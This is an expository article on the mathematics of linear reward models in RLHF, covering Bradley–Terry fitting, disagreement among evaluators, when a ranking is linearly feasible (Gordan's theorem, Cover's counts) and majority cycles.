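# Linear reward models and rankings learned from evaluators who disagree

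## Reward models, rankings and evaluators who disagree

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. Companies train reward models on people's judgments and then use the scores to change how their language models answer. The simplest kind, the linear reward model, describes each response by a list of numerical properties, multiplies each property by a weight and adds up the products, using the same weights for every response.

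A reward model ranks responses by scoring them. When the people who judge the responses disagree, there may be no set of weights that satisfies their combined judgments, even if each person's ranking is consistent. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, covers how to combine many rankings into one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied it to linear rewards and named the resulting field linear social choice. Below, an option is a thing to rank, usually a response to a prompt, and an evaluator is a person or written principle whose comparisons serve as training data.

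### How comparisons become a reward model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions rather than just continue text. They then collect comparisons, in which an evaluator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers ask for comparisons because people often give them more easily and reliably than absolute scores, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

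The last step has a standard mathematical form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out. Write π for the language model under training, π_base for the model at the start of this step, and r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Training looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's responses have drifted from the old model's, and the number β sets how much drift the developers tolerate. If training reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(β·r). If one response scores 0.2 above another, the odds between them therefore shift in its favor by a factor of about 1.2 when β = 1 and about 7.4 when β = 10. A small reward error that puts two responses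 in the wrong order can thus cause a large error in what the language model writes.

According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), scalar reward models fitted to pairwise preferences remain the standard in RLHF, though RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Meta recently used such a reward model in production. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had annotators rank pairs of chat responses by how engaging they were, trained a reward model to score each response separately, and used the scores to guide reinforcement learning for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists "preference selection" among the ways paid workers help improve the company's models.

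### Features and shared weights

A feature vector is the list of numbers that describes an option. For example, three possible answers to a medical question could each have scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, warmth and brevity. A linear reward is the inner product of a weight vector θ and an option's feature vector, written r(a) = ⟨θ, x_a⟩ for an option a with features x_a. If θ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), accuracy has the most weight, and the first answer below, which scores 9, 3 and 4, has a reward of 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.2.

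| Option | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| b | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.4 |
| c | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |

Under these weights, b ranks first, a second and c third. A strict ranking is feasible if some weight vector reproduces it, and an exact test determines whether a given ranking is feasible.

The same three weights score every option, so the model can also score responses that no evaluator has seen. For example, a fourth answer, d, with features (4, 7, 4) has a reward of 2.0 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 4.9, and nobody had to compare it with another answer. A method that stored a separate score for each response could not do this, which matters because a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of new responses.

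The drawback is that developers cannot change one answer's score without changing others. Suppose an evaluator insists that a is better than b, and the developers raise the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 to get that result. Now a scores 7.1 and b scores 7.0, but c has also risen from 5.5 to 6.0 and d from 4.9 to 5.3, though the evaluator expressed no view about either. For any given weights, the order of two answers depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. For a and b, this difference is (3, −5, −1). Two answers to an unrelated question, e with features (8, 2, 6) and f with features (5, 7, 7), have the same difference. Any weights that place a above b must therefore place e above f by the same margin.

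In a real system, the features are usually an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text. The reward model applies a small linear layer, called the head, to this embedding. The theory analyses a linear head on a fixed embedding. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a convenient special case because developers often train the embedding along with the head.

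### Profiles, majorities and unanimity

Ge and colleagues give each evaluator their own weight vector, but the learner has access only to the ranking each vector produces. A profile is the collection of these rankings, one per evaluator. In the profile below, three people agree on every answer's score on all three features and differ only in how they weight the features.

| Main concern | Weights | a | b | c | Ranking |
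|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.2 | a, b, c |
| Warmth | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 4.3 | 7.3 | 4.7 | b, c, a |
| Brevity | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 7.7 | c, b, a |

A majority comparison is one on which more than half the evaluators agree. In this profile, two of the three evaluators prefer b to a, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The ranking b, c, a matches all three majority comparisons, so it is the profile's majority ranking. Some profiles have no majority ranking.

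A comparison is unanimous when every evaluator agrees on it. All three people rank b above d, because b has higher marks on every feature and their weights are positive. A method of learning rewards satisfies unanimity if it always gives the higher reward to an option that everyone prefers. Economists call this property Pareto optimality. It is a weak requirement, and every standard voting rule satisfies it when the rule can return any ranking.

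Full rankings are an idealisation, since actual datasets contain scattered pairwise choices, each from a handful of people. Ge and colleagues do not regard this simplification as essential to their results.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward to comparisons, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength, and the chance that an evaluator picks b over a is b's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to the option's reward turns this into

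P(b preferred to a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(b) − r(a)))),

which is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give 50%. The rewards of 6.4 and 6.2 in the first table give b a 55% chance against a. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so the numbers have no meaning as absolute amounts of quality.

Training chooses the reward under which the recorded choices are most probable. This amounts to minimising a loss, a total penalty to which each comparison contributes

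ln(1 + e^(−(reward of the chosen option − reward of the rejected one))).

With a gap of 0.2 in favour of b, an evaluator who picks b adds about 0.60 to the loss and one who picks a adds about 0.80. The penalty shrinks as the gap widens in favour of the evaluator's choice, but it never reaches zero. When evaluators disagree, changing the gap lowers the penalty for one choice and raises it for the other. If two evaluators choose b and one chooses a, the loss on that pair alone is lowest at a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, where the model's probability for b is two thirds.

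For a linear reward, the gap is ⟨θ, x_b − x_a⟩, where x_b and x_a are the features of the preferred option and the other option. We call x_b − x_a the difference vector of the comparison, and θ fits the comparison when the inner product is positive. Fitting the model is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the dissenting choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Diverging Preferences* as standard practice when several people label the same pair. A two-to-one split then produces the same training label as a unanimous vote.

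### Noise and real differences in values

The Bradley–Terry model has a single reward, so when developers fit it to everyone's choices at once, all disagreement appears as random variation around that reward. This is sometimes accurate, because people get tired, misread a response or are confused by unclear guidelines. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes such disagreement as noise, meaning unwanted variation that hides the true label, and distinguishes it from disagreement that arises because the task requires people to use their own beliefs and experience.

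If the three evaluators above shared one standard but applied it carelessly, a few thousand more comparisons would average out their errors. Because they do not share a standard, more comparisons would only establish more precisely that two in three prefer b to a. They would not settle how a single reward should treat the third evaluator's preference. For this reason, Ge and colleagues judge reward learning by properties such as unanimity rather than by how well it recovers a common truth.

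A study by Zhang and colleagues helps show how much real disagreement is of this second sort. They examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Neither count of divided pairs includes those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of the divided pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. One such pair contained a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

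That is decent evidence against treating disagreement as mostly carelessness, though the researchers used their judgment to sort the cases and agreed with one another only moderately. It is weaker evidence of a deep conflict over values. A linear model can easily represent a taste for short answers as a high weight on brevity. In about a fifth of the cases, however, people could reasonably read the prompt in two ways, such as an instruction to pretend to be a database server, so the evaluators may have been answering different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no preference until someone asks for one, in which case their labels reflect neither a shared standard nor a personal value.

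Whether a developer should preserve a disagreement also depends on the evaluators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the first, annotators extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, for example by applying a company policy. They have a fixed target, so a majority vote is a sensible way to remove their mistakes. In the second, annotators supply evidence. A majority vote may again be defensible on a plain matter of fact, but if the question is what a community finds offensive, the developer is trying to estimate the split itself. In the third, annotators have authority as representatives of the people the system will affect, and how to combine their views becomes a question of fairness that no statistical argument can settle.

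### Three separate questions

A scalar reward assigns one number to each option, and here the numbers need not depend on the options' features. It fits a set of comparisons if the preferred option in each comparison has the higher number. The majority comparisons among a, b and c can be fitted by giving b three points, c two and a one. No scalar reward would fit if majorities preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, because a's number would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's, which is impossible.

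Requiring the reward to be linear is a stricter condition. A linear reward fits the same three answers, because the warmth-minded evaluator's weights already produce the order b, c, a. But suppose a majority also prefers e to f, the two answers to the unrelated question. Separate scores for the five options could fit that preference too, but no weight vector can. In terms of feature vectors, a minus b equals e minus f, so any weights that put b above a must also put f above e.

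Training may not find a reward that fits every majority comparison, even when one exists. In the three-person profile, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over the nine comparisons gives the majority ranking, with b about 0.47 above c and c about 0.47 above a. This case is easy because three weights are enough to set the gaps between three answers freely. With five or more options, three weights are not enough, and the weights with the lowest total loss can rank options differently from weights that fit every majority comparison.

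## When a linear reward can reproduce a given ranking

Consider a fixed ranking of m options, regardless of who produced it. Each option has d features, so it is a point in d-dimensional space, and θ is a list of d weights. Whether any θ reproduces the ranking depends only on where these points lie, and a short calculation can always determine the answer.

### Half-spaces of weights

A linear reward ranks a above b when ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive. The weights that make this inner product zero, and so leave a and b tied, form a hyperplane through the origin (a line with two weights, a plane with three). The hyperplane divides the other weights into two half-spaces, one where a ranks above b and one where b ranks above a. For the medical answers a and b in the earlier table, x_a − x_b = (3, −5, −1), so a ranks above b for all weights with 3θ₁ > 5θ₂ + θ₃.

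Each comparison confines θ to a half-space, and θ reproduces a ranking when it lies in all of these half-spaces. A ranking of m options contains m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, but only the m − 1 comparisons between adjacent options matter, because if a scores above b and b scores above c, then a scores above c.

Ge and colleagues call a ranking feasible if the half-spaces share an interior point, meaning a weight vector that can move slightly in any direction without changing the order. This rules out θ = 0, which gives every option a reward of zero and would otherwise agree with every ranking. The shared region is a cone because multiplying θ by any positive number scales every gap between rewards equally and preserves their order. The hyperplanes for all pairs of options divide the space of weights into these cones, one for each feasible ranking.

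The weights need not be positive. In the earlier example, answer d had lower marks than b for accuracy, warmth and brevity. A ranking with d above b is still feasible, but only with a negative weight on at least one of the three. A developer who finds that absurd can require every weight to be positive, which adds one more half-space for each weight.

Many of the comparisons between neighbours are also redundant. Five yes-or-no features describe 32 options, so a ranking of all of them has 31 neighbouring pairs. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, report that when every feature counts in an option's favour, the region of a feasible ranking never has more than eight sides. At most eight of the 31 comparisons are therefore needed, and the rest follow from them.

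### A linear program that tests a ranking

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, and standard software solves large ones quickly. To test a ranking, Ge and colleagues ask the software for a θ that satisfies

⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ ≥ 1 for every adjacent pair, a ranked just above b.

The right-hand side is 1 because linear programs cannot express "greater than zero" directly. Using 1 excludes no feasible ranking, because if some θ reproduces the ranking with a smallest gap of 0.01, then 100θ reproduces it with a smallest gap of 1. The ranking is therefore feasible exactly when the program has a solution.

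As an example, consider the ranking a, c, b of the three medical answers, which none of the three evaluators in the earlier profile held. The two constraints are

4θ₁ − θ₂ − 5θ₃ ≥ 1 and −θ₁ − 4θ₂ + 4θ₃ ≥ 1.

The weights θ = (9/11, 0, 5/11) satisfy both with equality and give rewards of about 9.2 for a, 8.2 for c and 7.2 for b. The ranking would suit someone who values accuracy and brevity but does not care about warmth.

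The program accepts any list of comparisons, even one that omits most pairs. If it finds a θ, that θ also ranks the remaining options, though some may tie.

### Gordan's theorem

When the program has no solution, Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about linear inequalities, identifies the reason. Let v₁, …, v_k be the difference vectors of the required comparisons. Exactly one of the following is true:

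- some θ has a positive inner product with every v_i, or
- some weights μ₁, …, μ_k, none negative and not all zero, satisfy μ₁v₁ + … + μ_kv_k = 0.

A set of comparisons that satisfies the second condition is a feature-balanced conflict. In the last section's small example, b had to rank above a, with difference vector (−3, 5, 1), and e above f, with difference vector (3, −5, −1). Giving each vector a weight of 1 makes their weighted sum zero.

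It is easy to prove that both conditions cannot hold together. Suppose that θ fits every comparison and that the weighted difference vectors also sum to zero. Then

0 = ⟨θ, μ₁v₁ + … + μ_kv_k⟩ = μ₁⟨θ, v₁⟩ + … + μ_k⟨θ, v_k⟩.

Every inner product on the right is positive, no μ_i is negative, and at least one μ_i is positive, so the right-hand side is greater than zero, which is a contradiction.

The harder half is to show that at least one condition holds. Suppose no weighted average of the difference vectors is zero, and let p be the average closest to the origin. Every v_i then satisfies ⟨p, v_i⟩ ≥ ⟨p, p⟩ > 0, since otherwise a small step from p towards v_i would give an average still closer to the origin. Setting θ = p therefore fits every comparison.

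The theorem is useful in practice because anyone can check either answer. A developer can show that a ranking is feasible by giving θ and scoring the options, or that it is infeasible by giving a feature-balanced conflict and adding up its vectors. If such a conflict exists, then one exists with at most d + 1 different comparisons, however many options there are. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result on weighted averages.

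### Conflicts as flows between options

Some conflicts would defeat any scalar reward, and others defeat only a linear one. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, separate the two by treating the weights as a flow. Draw an arrow from a to b for each required comparison of a over b, and let an amount μ_ab flow along it. The net flow at an option, ν_a, is the amount that leaves it minus the amount that arrives. Collecting the terms for each option then gives

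Σ μ_ab (x_a − x_b) = Σ ν_a x_a,

with the first sum over comparisons and the second over options. The net flows always add up to zero, since whatever leaves one option arrives at another.

Suppose first that the net flow is zero at every option. If an arrow from a to b carries flow, then flow must also leave b, along an arrow to some option c. The same holds at c, and so on. Because there are finitely many options, this path must eventually return to one it has already visited. The arrows between the two visits form a cycle, which no scalar reward can fit. Conversely, sending one unit along each arrow of a cycle gives a flow whose net is zero at every option.

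If some net flows are not zero, the sum can vanish only because the features of the options cancel. In that case no linear reward fits the required comparisons, but a scalar reward still does if they contain no cycle, because we can order the options consistently and assign them descending scores. The absence of a cycle needs a separate check, because a long list of comparisons can contain both a cycle and, elsewhere, a cancellation of features.

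A single strict ranking never contains a cycle, so some scalar reward always fits it. If no linear reward can reproduce the ranking, the only cause is the choice of features.

### Three options on a line

Nasipuri and colleagues give the smallest example. It has one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 for options a, b and c, so their rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. A positive θ ranks them c, b, a, and a negative θ ranks them a, b, c. The other four rankings are infeasible, including both that put b first.

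If a, b and c have feature values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can rank b above both a and c. The difference vectors, b minus a and b minus c, are 1 and −1, which sum to zero. Equivalently, the net flow is 2 at b and −1 at each of the others, and the features weighted by these flows cancel, since 2 × 1 − 0 − 2 = 0. A scalar reward that need not be linear in the features can satisfy both comparisons by giving b the highest score.

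People commonly prefer answers that are neither too short nor too long. An evaluator with this preference ranks the middle-length answer first, but a reward that is linear in length can favour only the longest or the shortest. The same limit applies with any number of features. When an option's features are a weighted average of other options' features, its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards, so it cannot be higher or lower than all of them.

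### Four corners of a square

No corner of a square is an average of the other three, so any of them can come first. A different restriction applies. Suppose one feature records whether the user asked for a code example (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the other whether the answer contains one. A sensible evaluator prefers code when the user asked for it and no code otherwise:

- (1, 1) over (1, 0), with difference vector (0, 1), and
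- (0, 0) over (0, 1), with difference vector (0, −1).

The two vectors sum to zero. A linear reward has only one weight for the presence of code, and that weight would have to be positive to fit the first comparison and negative to fit the second, so no linear reward fits both. A scalar reward that gives one point when the answer matches the request and zero otherwise does fit both.

This evaluator breaks a condition that Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, calls independence of equal subalternatives. If two options have the same values on some features, the order between them must not depend on those values. Every linear reward satisfies this condition. An evaluator whose view of one feature depends on another will usually violate it, and here the violation is reasonable.

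### Five yes-or-no features

A ranking can meet this condition, with no such dependence between features, and still have no suitable weights. In 1949, the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti conjectured the opposite in an equivalent form, as a claim about beliefs. Suppose a person ranks events by how likely they are, where each event is a set of basic outcomes, and adding the same new outcomes to two events never changes their order. De Finetti conjectured that some assignment of probabilities must then reproduce the person's ranking. If we read outcomes as features and probabilities as weights, this becomes a claim about linear rewards.

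Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted it in 1959 with a ranking of the 32 sets that five outcomes can form. The version below comes from Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, with features 2 and 3 exchanged. Think of answers that a grader has marked against five yes-or-no criteria, where {1, 3} stands for an answer that meets the first and third criteria only. The ranking includes these four comparisons:

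| Preferred | Rejected | Difference vector | Gap under weights (7, 16, 10, 20, 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | {4} | (1, 0, 1, −1, 0) | 17 − 20 = −3 |
| {1, 4} | {2, 3} | (1, −1, −1, 1, 0) | 27 − 26 = 1 |
| {3, 4} | {1, 5} | (−1, 0, 1, 1, −1) | 30 − 29 = 1 |
| {2, 5} | {1, 3, 4} | (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1) | 38 − 37 = 1 |

On the preferred side, features 1, 3 and 4 appear twice each and features 2 and 5 once each. The counts on the rejected side are the same, so the difference vectors sum to zero. Whatever the weights, the four gaps in the last column must also sum to zero, and at most three of them can be positive. (Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, gives the four comparisons as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg made them, each the other way round. They cancel just as well.)

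Each of the eight answers in the table occurs in only one comparison, so there is no cycle. A scalar reward can give one point to each preferred answer and none to the others. The two comparisons about code examples contradicted each other, but here the conflict arises only when all four comparisons are combined.

A linear reward can almost reproduce this ranking. Maclagan reverses the order of {1, 3} and {4}, and of the three pairs formed by adding feature 2, feature 5 or both to each side. The weights in the last column of the table then reproduce the order of all 32 options.

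No smaller example exists. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011) report in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* that every ranking that satisfies de Finetti's conditions has suitable weights when there are fewer than five features. They also report that no conflict within such a ranking can consist of only two or three comparisons. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also proved that, in general, such a ranking has suitable weights exactly when no list of its comparisons, with repeats allowed, contains every feature equally often on both sides. This is Gordan's theorem for yes-or-no features, where whole-number weights on the comparisons are enough and a weight of 2 means listing a comparison twice.

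With more features, conflicts can be harder to spot. Slinko reports that for every number of features from 7 to 13, there are rankings in which the shortest conflict involves as many different comparisons as there are features. In one ranking over seven features, the shortest conflict uses seven comparisons, one of them counted twice. Someone who inspected such a ranking a few comparisons at a time would miss the conflict, but the linear program would detect it.

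Snow argues that a person whose beliefs about events follow one of these rankings has something to regret. If the person may choose one event from each pair in the table and wins a dollar for each chosen event that occurs, the ranking implies that the four chosen events have better prospects than the four rejected ones, yet both sets pay the same whichever outcome occurs. That argument depends on dollars adding up. The merits of an answer need not add up, since meeting one criterion may make another more or less important. An infeasible ranking of answers is therefore evidence against the linear model and little evidence about the evaluator's rationality.

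### How many rankings are feasible

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the rankings that a linear reward can reproduce. He gave the example of an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes, and asked how many different rankings the judge could produce by changing the weights.

Let Q(m, d) be this number for m options with d features, where the options are in general position, meaning that their features satisfy no special coincidences. Cover's recurrence is

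Q(m + 1, d) = Q(m, d) + m · Q(m, d − 1),

with Q(m, 1) = 2 for any m of at least 2, and Q(2, d) = 2. The proof adds one option at a time. A new option brings m new hyperplanes, one for its tie with each old option. The old hyperplanes cut each new one into Q(m, d − 1) pieces, because a hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Each piece splits one old region into two and so creates one more feasible ranking.

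If the new option ties with both a and b, then a and b also tie with each other. Two new hyperplanes therefore meet only on an old boundary, so their contributions add up.

With two features, the recurrence gives m(m − 1) feasible rankings. Counting directly gives the same number. The m options form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes one line through the origin. These lines divide the plane into m(m − 1) sectors, one for each feasible ranking. The table lists values for up to five features.

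| Options | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 | 720 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 128,288 | 3,628,800 |

Two features can thus produce 12 of the 24 rankings of four options, but only 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten. Five features can produce only about 3.5% of the rankings of ten options. For a fixed number of features d, the number of feasible rankings of m options grows roughly as m to the power 2(d − 1), far more slowly than the total number of rankings, which is m factorial.

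The positions of the options affect which rankings are feasible, but not how many. Cover compares four points that form a quadrilateral with four points where one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Both arrangements have 12 feasible rankings. Any point of the quadrilateral can come first, but the point inside the triangle can never come first or last, for the same reason that the middle option on a line cannot.

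Cover's definition of general position is slightly too weak. In the plane, it requires only that no three points lie on a line, so the corners of a square qualify. But a square has 8 feasible rankings, not the 12 that Cover's formula gives, because its opposite sides are parallel, and the options at the ends of one side tie at the same weights as those at the ends of the opposite side. Smith (2014) uses a stricter condition that excludes such coincidences and proves that Cover's number is the maximum for any arrangement. Options with yes-or-no features have many parallel differences, which can only reduce the number of feasible rankings.

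Cover also turned the count into a probability. If one of the m! rankings is chosen uniformly at random, the chance that it is feasible equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 tails in m − 2 independent coin flips, where the coins land heads with probability 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/m. For four options and two features, there are two coins and at most one may land tails, so the chance is 1 − (2/3 × 3/4) = 1/2, which matches the count of 12 feasible rankings out of 24. The rule comes from dividing the recurrence by (m + 1)!. With probability 1/(m + 1), adding an option leaves the number of available dimensions unchanged, and otherwise it reduces that number by one.

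Most of these coins land tails, so nearly every additional option uses up a dimension, and the share of rankings that are feasible falls close to zero soon after m passes d. Nasipuri and colleagues use an embedding of 768 numbers in their main experiment on real preference data. If the responses are in general position, a linear reward on an embedding of this size can reproduce every ranking of 769 responses, about half of the rankings of 775, and fewer than one in a trillion of the rankings of 800.

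These shares overstate the practical difficulty. Real evaluators' preferences tend to follow properties of the text that an embedding records, so a tiny share of all possible rankings may include most of those that anyone holds. Preference data also rarely amounts to a full ranking, because evaluators usually compare responses to the same prompt, not across prompts. Separate pairs are much easier to fit. According to a related formula that Cover cites, if the difference vectors are in general position, a linear reward can fit any pattern of choices on up to d pairs, and half of all possible patterns on 2d pairs (1,536 pairs with 768 features).

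### Why d + 1 options pose no difficulty

In the table, every ranking is feasible as long as there are at most d + 1 options. The reason is that there are then enough weights to choose the rewards freely. Fix one option, a, and take the difference vectors from a to each of the other m − 1 options. If m is at most d + 1, there are at most d of these vectors, and in general position they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The equations

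⟨θ, x_b − x_a⟩ = t_b for every other option b

then have a solution for any numbers t_b. A developer can write down the desired gaps, in any order and of any size, and solve for θ. Nasipuri and colleagues reach the same result through flows. In general position, the features can cancel only if at least d + 2 options have a non-zero net flow.

General position is essential to the condition. If three options lie on a line, the middle one cannot come first, even with a hundred features. The answers a, b, e and f from the medical example and the unrelated question are also not in general position. With four answers and three features, m equals d + 1, but the answers are the corners of a parallelogram, so a linear reward cannot rank both b over a and e over f.

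With d features and exactly d + 2 options, a linear reward can reproduce d/(d + 2) of the possible rankings, which is half of them for two features and 80% for eight. Nasipuri and colleagues' claim that most rankings are unavailable once the number of options, m, exceeds d + 1 is therefore too strong. Smith explains the share by placing one option at the centre of d + 1 others that are all equally far apart. The outer options can appear in any order, and the central one can take any place except first and last, which leaves d of the d + 2 places.

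### The best attainable margin

Feasibility is a yes-or-no property, and some feasible rankings only just qualify. Nasipuri and colleagues measure how comfortably a linear reward can satisfy a set of comparisons by its best attainable margin,

κ = max over θ of the smallest ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ among the required comparisons,

where every entry of θ must lie between −1 and 1. Without that limit, anyone could enlarge the margin at will by scaling up the weights. The margin is positive when the comparisons are feasible. Otherwise it is zero, which θ = 0 always attains.

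For the corners of a square, take the ranking (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0). The reward gaps between consecutive corners in this ranking are θ₂, θ₁ − θ₂ and θ₂. The best choice is θ = (1, 0.5), which makes all three gaps 0.5, so κ = 0.5. The earlier linear program requires gaps of at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are (2, 1). Dividing the minimum gap of 1 by the larger weight, 2, gives the same margin of 0.5.

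When the margin is small, a slight shift in the weights can reverse the order of items whose rewards are nearly equal. A small margin also matters for any method that requires a fixed gap between rewards, since a linear reward can reproduce a ranking and still fall short of that gap. The margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the features, so scoring them out of 100 rather than 10 makes every margin ten times as large.

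The size of a ranking's region gives another measure of robustness. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues define a ranking's stability in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) as the share of all permitted weight directions that produce it. One of their examples is CSMetrics, a website that scores computer science departments on the citations they have received and those they are predicted to receive. Varying the weights on these two features can produce 336 different rankings of the top 100 departments. A weighting parameter of 0.3 gives a ranking that puts Cornell eleventh and occupies 0.3% of the possible weightings, which is the average for the 336 rankings. The most stable ranking occupies 2% and puts Cornell tenth.

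## How disagreement produces orderings that no linear reward can satisfy

Even when three people each rank answers by a weighted sum of the same features, there may be no weighted sum that produces the group's majority ordering. In the examples below, every evaluator has a linear reward, so each person's ranking is feasible. The developer wants one linear reward that agrees with the majority on every pair the evaluators judge.

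A linear reward can fail to match majority preferences in three ways. The preferences may form a cycle, which no scalar reward can fit. They may form a consistent ranking that no linear reward can produce. Or they may concern different prompts, with no response in common, and conflict only because the same weights score every prompt.

In all three cases, the comparisons contain a feature-balanced conflict, in which the weighted difference vectors sum to zero. By Gordan's theorem, no θ can fit every comparison in such a conflict. An evaluator's own θ fits every comparison they agree with, so no evaluator can agree with them all, and each is in the minority at least once.

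If everyone judges every pair, a conflict between majorities involves at least three comparisons. Suppose ten evaluators produced a conflict of only two comparisons. Each evaluator would have to dissent from at least one of the two, which makes at least ten dissents. But at most four of ten people can dissent from a majority, so two comparisons allow at most eight. If a conflict involves exactly three comparisons, at least one of them has the support of no more than two thirds of the evaluators.

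The earlier conflict about code examples had only two comparisons, with opposite difference vectors. It came from one evaluator whose preferences were not linear. A majority vote among linear evaluators who all judged both pairs could not have produced it.

### Majority cycles

Take three features and three options, each with a 1 on one feature and 0 on the others: a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). An evaluator's reward for an option is then just the weight on that option's feature. Three evaluators have these weights:

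| Weights | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | a, b, c |
| (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 | c, a, b |

Each pair of options splits them two to one, with a different person in the minority each time:

| Majority preference | Evaluators in favour | Evaluator against | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) | (1, −1, 0) |
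| b over c | (3, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | (0, 1, −1) |
| c over a | (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

If each comparison has weight 1, the difference vectors sum to zero. Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so the net flow at every option is also zero. The comparisons form a cycle, so no scalar reward, linear or not, can satisfy them all.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no ties, a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The theorem applies when each response can have any score, so it does not show whether a linear reward can represent those preferences.

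When every pair of options has a majority preference, any cycle of more than three options contains a cycle of three. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a. If a majority also prefers c to a, then a, b and c form a cycle. Otherwise a majority prefers a to c, and a, c and d form a cycle. Repeating this step shortens a longer cycle until three options remain.

The evaluators do not have to be equally numerous. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same pattern with three types of annotator, where the cycle occurs when each type makes up less than half the population. For example, if the three evaluators in the table have shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, then 65% prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a.

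Any scalar reward must contradict at least one of these majorities. With unequal shares, the developer could choose to contradict the narrowest majority. In the original example all three majorities are two to one, so the comparisons provide no basis for choosing. Averaging the three weight vectors doesn't help either, because the average is (2, 2, 2), which makes all three options tie.

Matching the size of each majority is even harder. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. In a cycle of three such preferences, the gaps would have to add up to about 2.08, but for any scalar reward they add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies this argument to three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

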